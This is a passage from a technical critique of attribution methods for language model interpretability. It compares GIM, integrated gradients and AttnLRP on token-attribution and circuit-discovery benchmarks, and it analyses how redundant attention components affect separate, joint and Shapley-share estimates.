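Edin and colleagues also tested GIM on input tokens, where the aim is to find which words in a prompt led to the answer. They ranked the tokens, replaced them one after another with a token that represents a space, and tracked the output. Let $z(x)$ be the output for the full prompt $x$, and $z(x_{-i})$ the output after replacing the $i$ highest-ranked of its $N$ tokens. Comprehensiveness is the average relative drop:

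$$\mathrm{Comp} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{z(x) - z(x_{-i})}{z(x)} .$$

Sufficiency uses the same formula but replaces the lowest-ranked tokens first. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because the output falls early when the top-ranked tokens are replaced first, and low sufficiency, because the output falls late when they are replaced last. Sufficiency can be negative if replacing unimportant tokens raises the output.

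Both measures involve joint removal, but redundancy affects them differently. Suppose a prompt has four tokens, A, B, C and D, and the output is 1 if at least one of A and B is present and 0 otherwise. A and B are then redundant, and C and D have no effect.

| Ranking, from most to least important | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A, C, D, B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
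| C, D, A, B | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Sufficiency is equally good in the first two rows because one redundant token is enough to preserve the output. Only the comprehensiveness score reflects that the second ranking puts B last. A method that recognises redundant tokens should therefore do especially well on comprehensiveness.

The tests used seven instruction-tuned models and six datasets, with 199 to 300 examples in each. These are the results from the 2025 version of the paper for FEVER, the fact-verification dataset, with comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second:

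| Model | Integrated gradients | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.47 / 0.02 | not run | 0.42 / −0.01 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.32 / 0.20 | not run | 0.39 / 0.09 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.32 | 0.62 / 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.51 / 0.59 | 0.75 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.65 / 0.52 | 0.69 / 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.03 / 0.67 | 0.61 / 0.23 | 0.51 / 0.31 |
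| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.54 / 0.61 | 0.68 / 0.49 | 0.68 / 0.41 |

GIM beats integrated gradients by a wide margin on the Llama and Qwen models, but integrated gradients is a weak baseline on those models. If we ranked the tokens at random, comprehensiveness and sufficiency would be equal on average, because removing tokens from either end of the ranking would remove a random set. On all five Llama and Qwen models, integrated gradients has higher sufficiency than comprehensiveness, so by this standard its ranking is worse than random. On Gemma-2 2B, where integrated gradients works properly, its comprehensiveness is higher than GIM's on FEVER and within 0.02 of GIM's on three other datasets.

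AttnLRP comes much closer to GIM's performance. Edin and colleagues found that GIM had the best scores for most combinations of model and dataset, but the differences are small. On FEVER, HateXplain, SciFact and the Twitter dataset, across the five models tested with both methods, both average 0.68 for comprehensiveness. GIM's average sufficiency is slightly better, at 0.41 compared with 0.44 for AttnLRP.

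### What the softmax correction adds

To see which of GIM's changes matter, Edin and colleagues applied its three rules in different combinations. The starting point was the ordinary gradient multiplied by the change in the input. These are the comprehensiveness scores for Gemma-2 2B on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles:

| Rules applied | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|
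| None | 0.09 |
| TSG | 0.09 |
| Gradient normalisation | 0.44 |
| Layernorm freeze and TSG | 0.09 |
| Gradient normalisation and TSG | 0.37 |
| Gradient normalisation and layernorm freeze | 0.53 |
| All three | 0.59 |

Gradient normalisation, which divides gradients at products, accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, TSG and frozen layer normalisation together do no better than the ordinary gradient. TSG raises the score by 0.06 when added to both gradient normalisation and frozen layer normalisation, but it lowers the score by 0.07 when added to gradient normalisation alone and has no effect on its own. For this model, shrinking the signal through queries and keys with gradient normalisation helped far more than amplifying it with TSG.

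BoolQ is one of the more favourable cases for TSG. A temperature of 1 leaves the softmax gradient unchanged, so we can isolate the effect of TSG by comparing GIM at temperatures of 1 and 2. Averaging the published scores over the six datasets gives:

| Model | Comprehensiveness without TSG | With TSG | Sufficiency without TSG | With TSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
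| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

TSG raised comprehensiveness in 17 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, lowered it in nine and made no difference in four. The average gain was less than 0.01. Sufficiency, for which lower scores are better, improved by about 0.03 on average, but over three-quarters of the net improvement came from Qwen-2.5 3B. On HateXplain alone, that model's score fell from 0.91 to 0.51.

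The gains were most consistent for Llama-3.2 1B, whose comprehensiveness rose on all six datasets. On the two sentiment datasets, however, this model answers "positive" almost regardless of the text. An attribution can still faithfully explain a constant answer, but we learn little from such cases about how the model combines evidence from several words.

Without TSG, GIM is also hard to distinguish from AttnLRP. On FEVER, GIM without TSG has comprehensiveness scores of 0.60, 0.76, 0.62 and 0.66 for the two smaller Llama models and the two Qwen models, and AttnLRP has 0.60, 0.75, 0.61 and 0.68. We should expect this because both methods divide gradients at products and use the ordinary softmax gradient. The small difference between full GIM and AttnLRP is therefore a second, rough measure of TSG's contribution, and it gives a similar result.

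### Temperature and the Qwen exception

After choosing a temperature of 2, Edin and colleagues tried seven others, from 1 to 100. They conclude that each combination of model and dataset has its own best temperature and that very high temperatures make the results worse.

The deterioration is surprisingly mild. A temperature of 100 shrinks a gap of 10 between two attention scores to 0.1, so the flattened weights are almost equal and the softmax gradient retains very little information about where the model was attending. Yet the average comprehensiveness is still 0.66, the same as without TSG, and the average sufficiency is about 0.33. If such a crude correction does so little harm, the test must be fairly insensitive to how accurately a method treats the softmax. A small gain or loss from TSG is therefore weak evidence of how well it estimates joint effects.

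The published results for the sweep also contain an error. All sixty scores for a temperature of 1.5 are identical to those for 2.5, presumably because someone copied one set over the other. We therefore can't tell how performance changes just above or just below 2.

Qwen-2.5 1.5B is the clearest exception to the claim that TSG helps. With TSG, comprehensiveness fell on five of the six datasets, including from 0.62 to 0.51 on FEVER, and sufficiency worsened on five. Edin and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model's gradients, which were about a hundred times larger than those of the other models, but they found no definite evidence for this.

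A plausible cause is a difference in how the attention weights are distributed, since TSG is sensitive to large numbers of small weights. The overall size of the gradients can't be the cause, because every rule in GIM is linear in the gradient from later layers, so scaling the output gradient scales every attribution equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Qwen-2.5 3B also seems to have had large gradients, yet TSG improved its scores. Comparing the flattened attention rows of the two Qwen models would be a simple way to check whether their distributions differ.

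Edin and colleagues did not establish in 2025 whether TSG helps by correcting self-repair. Sorting the test examples by the amount of redundancy in their attention rows could show whether it does. If so, TSG's gains should be concentrated in the examples with the most redundancy.

All these tests of the separate rules used token attribution, so they don't measure how much TSG contributed to GIM's CPR of 2.13. TSG could matter more for finding circuits than for token attribution, because a circuit has to include the components that direct attention. Running the circuit track again with the temperature set to 1 would measure TSG's contribution and take as much compute as the original GIM run.

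## When the joint effect is the right quantity to estimate

GIM scores well on some circuit tests but often does worse than ordinary attribution patching at predicting the effect of patching one head. This may be partly because the two kinds of test measure different things. When attention scores are redundant, their separate and joint effects differ so much that a method that predicts one well will predict the other badly.

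### The firing squad

Edin and colleagues motivate TSG with an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would be fatal. If we stop only one soldier from firing, the prisoner still dies, so testing each soldier separately suggests that neither is responsible. We have to stop both to see that the shots caused the death.

Mueller (2024) calls this overdetermination in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* and traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, under which something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. Activation patching tests for this kind of dependence, so it systematically misses overdetermined causes, and averaging over more prompts of the same kind would not help.

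The analogy only covers components that are already active. Suppose a third soldier fires only if the other two do not. To save the prisoner, we have to stop all three, although the third soldier never fired. That soldier should be part of a plan to prevent the death but not part of an explanation of it. Removal experiments can't distinguish the third soldier from one who did fire, because in both cases the prisoner survives only if we stop all three. To tell them apart, we also need to know what each soldier did before we intervened.

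Backup heads can behave like the reserve soldier. GIM multiplies a gradient by the change in a component's output between two prompts, so a backup that is inactive on both prompts gets zero attribution, however much we modify the gradient. That is reasonable for explaining the original answer, but a serious omission for removing the behaviour. Real backups may be less extreme, since the eight known ones in GPT-2 Small were already contributing to the answer before Gong and colleagues ablated the name-movers.

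### Three answers for one score

In the three-position head, whose first two positions are redundant and share 99% of the attention, we can rate the first score in three ways, using a reduction of 6:

| Quantity | Fall in output | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effect: lower only the first score | 0.0098 | Choosing one component to edit |
| Joint effect: lower the first two scores | 0.793 | Finding every part of a circuit |
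| Shapley share of the joint effect | 0.396 | Dividing credit |

Activation patching measures the separate effect, and Zhang and Wang treat its result as the ground truth. The small number is correct. If an engineer can edit only one of the two keys, the output will fall by about 1%, and a method that predicts a fall of 0.793 overestimates the effect by a factor of 81.

An engineer who wants to remove the behaviour needs the joint effect, because editing either key alone will fail. But the joint effect is a property of the pair of scores. Crediting each score with the full 0.793 would give a total of 1.586, which is more than the head's entire output.

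The Shapley share avoids this double counting. It averages what a score adds when it falls first and what it adds when it falls second:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left[\Delta_1 + (\Delta_{12} - \Delta_2)\right].$$

Here the two falls are 0.0098 and 0.783, which average 0.396. The shares add up to the joint effect, but changing only the first score never lowers the output by 0.396. The share also depends on how many positions are redundant. If three positions split the same 0.99 of attention, each gets a share of 0.264, although lowering all three scores still reduces the output by 0.793.

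A Shapley share can't distinguish redundancy from dependence. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot would be fatal, stopping one soldier doesn't save the prisoner. If a safe opens only when two people both turn a key, stopping either person keeps it closed. Yet each person's Shapley share is one half in both cases.

Edin and colleagues designed TSG to approximate the joint effect, but its estimate for the first score, a fall of 0.186, matches none of the three answers. The estimate is about 19 times the separate effect and about half the Shapley share.

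### One component can move several scores

Changing one component is not the same as changing one attention score. Suppose one component in an early layer helps to determine both redundant keys, and another helps to determine only the first. Removing either component lowers the scores it affects by 6:

| Component removed | True effect of removing it alone | Ordinary gradient | TSG |
|---|---|---|---|
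| Affects both keys | 0.793 | 0.059 | 0.372 |
| Affects only the first key | 0.0098 | 0.030 | 0.186 |

The separate effect of the component that affects both keys is the joint effect of the scores, so someone who cares only about activation patching should want an estimate that includes the interaction. Including the interaction makes the estimate worse for the component that affects only one key.

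Edin and colleagues concede that the right target depends on the causal question, and that we should estimate the joint effect only if a perturbation would change several interacting scores. TSG assumes that every perturbation does so, an assumption they call naive. Neither gradient distinguishes the two cases in the table. Both assign the component that affects two keys exactly twice the attribution of the other, although its true effect is 81 times as large.

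Finding which scores a component moves is hard when many layers lie in between, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with depth. We could patch the component and look at the scores, but that forward pass would also give us the component's exact effect, so we wouldn't need an estimate. A useful correction would have to predict the affected scores with less compute than that forward pass.

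Another approach is to change the output measure. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest measuring the attention from a name-mover head to the correct name to find the components that control the head. If we measure the first attention score itself, a component that lowers it by 6 has an effect of 6, because no softmax comes between the component and the score. We can then find what feeds each redundant position, but we need a separate experiment to learn whether those positions affect the final answer.

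Mueller used a similar approach on Pythia-70M. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no components that influence it. Mueller made the feature's activation the new target and found a chain of features leading to it, which detect first numbers, then number sequences, then increasing sequences. However, tracing every such local influence would soon make the circuit too large to interpret.

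### Patching in both directions

Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising a clean run as a test of whether a component is necessary, and denoising a corrupted run as a test of whether it is sufficient. The same labels appear in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's responses. When components are redundant, each is sufficient on its own, but no single one is necessary.

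In the three-position head, suppose the corrupted run lowers the first two scores by 6 each. Corrupting one score in the clean run reduces the output by 0.0098, while restoring one score in the corrupted run raises it by 0.783. The average of the two is the Shapley share, and their difference, 0.773, is the size of the interaction. Patching in both directions therefore gives all three answers for a pair of scores.

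Averaging the two directions also works for larger groups if all the interactions are pairwise. It fails for three redundant positions, where the average is 0.389 but the true share is 0.264.

A first-order estimate can reveal redundancy if we take the gradient in the corrupted run. The estimated gain in output from restoring one score is then 0.475, compared with the true gain of 0.783. The usual estimate from the clean run is 0.030. But if the corruption lowers the scores by 12, the softmax is flat in the corrupted run too, and the estimate from that run is 0.004 when the true gain is 0.980.

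*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses both noising and denoising to sort the edges of a circuit. It assigns an edge to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and to an ADDER, whose inputs add up, if both do.

Chen and colleagues also show why a circuit can perform well and still leave out important parts. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour on its own, which requires only one edge from each OR gate. It is complete if removing it destroys the behaviour, which requires every edge from each OR gate but only one from each AND gate. For the redundant head, a circuit with one of the two keys can be faithful but incomplete, because the model still works after we remove the circuit.

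The sorting depends on comparable cutoffs for noising and denoising. If the noising cutoff is looser, some additive edges will pass only that cutoff and be misclassified as AND edges. Chen and colleagues propose a misalignment score to detect this problem. Real components can also fall between the categories, since partial redundancy gives a small effect in one direction and a larger one in the other.

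Denoising can also miss components that contribute to a behaviour. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron activates on the combination. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps, while restoring any earlier part alone leaves another part corrupted.

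Denoising also doesn't reliably find redundant heads in practice. Zhang and Nanda patched clean head outputs into corrupted runs of GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They detected only one of the three name-mover heads when they measured effects by logit difference. They counted a head as detected only if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. That criterion is strict, but researchers often use such cutoffs to decide which heads to study.

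### Reporting interactions as separate terms

We can also keep the interaction as a separate term. For the redundant head, this gives a fall of 0.0098 for each score and a further fall of 0.773 for the pair. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris develop a general version, which splits a function into its average value and contributions from each input, each pair, and so on up to the full set. To remove an input, they replace it with random draws from a chosen distribution and average the results.

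Their worked example is the product $xy$ at the values $x_0$ and $y_0$. Start with the product, then subtract its average, the contribution of $x_0$ for an average $y$, and the contribution of $y_0$ for an average $x$. What remains is the interaction:

$$x_0y_0 - E[xy] - E[y](x_0 - E[x]) - E[x](y_0 - E[y]) = (x_0 - E[x])(y_0 - E[y]) - \mathrm{Cov}(x,y).$$

The covariance removes the part of the interaction we would expect because $x$ and $y$ tend to vary together. For the sum $x+y$, the interaction is zero.

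This distinguishes the gates that Shapley shares confuse. Let each input be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and explain the output when both are 1:

| Gate | Average output | First input | Second input | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |
| OR | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1 |

Each input has the same individual contribution in both gates, but the sign of the interaction shows whether the inputs depend on each other or duplicate each other.

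The method is difficult to apply because there are so many terms. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2\times10^{43}$ subsets. Each term also takes repeated runs to estimate, because the method averages over random replacements. Stopping at pairs is feasible for a small model, but it can miss redundancy among three or more components.

As a check that takes less compute, MacLeod and colleagues suggest ablating a chosen set of components together and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. Once we have the separate effects, this takes only one more run. A difference proves that some of the components interact, but doesn't identify which ones. If there is no difference, the components may not interact, or OR-like and AND-like interactions may cancel.

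### Why GIM can lead on one test and trail on the other

Suppose an output gets 1 from an OR gate with inputs A and B, and 0.1 from an independent component C. The separate effects of A, B and C are 0, 0 and 0.1, while their Shapley shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. If a circuit can contain only one component, ranking by separate effects selects C and recovers 9% of the output, whereas ranking by Shapley shares selects A or B and recovers 91%.

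The shares still predict the effect of patching A or B alone very poorly. If we use them to choose a two-component circuit, we pick both A and B, although either one together with C would recover the whole output. Ranking by separate effects is not reliably better for a circuit of two, because it leaves A and B tied with every irrelevant component in the model.

GIM could behave similarly, since circuit tests patch all the excluded components together. Zhang and Wang explain the conflict differently, saying that GIM aims at accuracy for edges and not for whole components. But we can patch edges one at a time too, and Edin and colleagues compare GIM with a method that does. The table shows its CPR alongside those of GIM and Zhang and Wang's five-step HVP correction, which they computed for each edge in isolation:

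| Model and task | Edge attribution patching | Five-step HVP | Exact single-edge patching | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 1.20 | 2.24 | 2.30 | 2.24 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | 0.26 | 1.76 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 1.33 | 0.85 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2 2B, indirect object | 1.29 | 2.15 | not run | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 1.49 | 1.97 | not run | 2.52 |
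| Gemma-2 2B, ARC-Easy | 1.08 | 1.94 | not run | 2.36 |

The HVP figures come from a different paper, but both papers used the public test set. The two papers' results for edge attribution patching are close except on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, where Zhang and Wang report 1.43.

The Qwen results fit the explanation well, because GIM finds circuits with a much higher CPR than exact patching does, even though exact patching measures separate effects without error. But on GPT-2, which has the best-documented backup heads, exact patching does slightly better than GIM. Correcting the estimates of separate effects also improved on edge attribution patching in all six settings, so much of the gain in CPR is possible without targeting joint effects.

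The HVP correction's scores are hard to explain. The correction approximates exact single-edge effects, so its circuits should score about the same as those from exact patching, but they score much higher on both Qwen tasks. Either the two experiments differed in some other way, or CPR rewards something besides accurate estimates of separate or joint effects, possibly overshoot. CMD penalises overshoot, and on that metric the HVP correction beat EAP-IG in five of the six settings, while GIM only tied with EAP-IG on average across the full benchmark.

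No one has tested the explanation's central step, that GIM overrates heads in single-head tests because those heads are redundant. To test it, we could patch each of the heads that GIM overrates most together with the components most likely to replace it. If the explanation is right, the joint effects should be much larger than the sums of the separate effects, and the difference should be greater than for heads that GIM rates accurately. Even then, the softmax correction might not be responsible, because GIM's other two rules also change its rankings.
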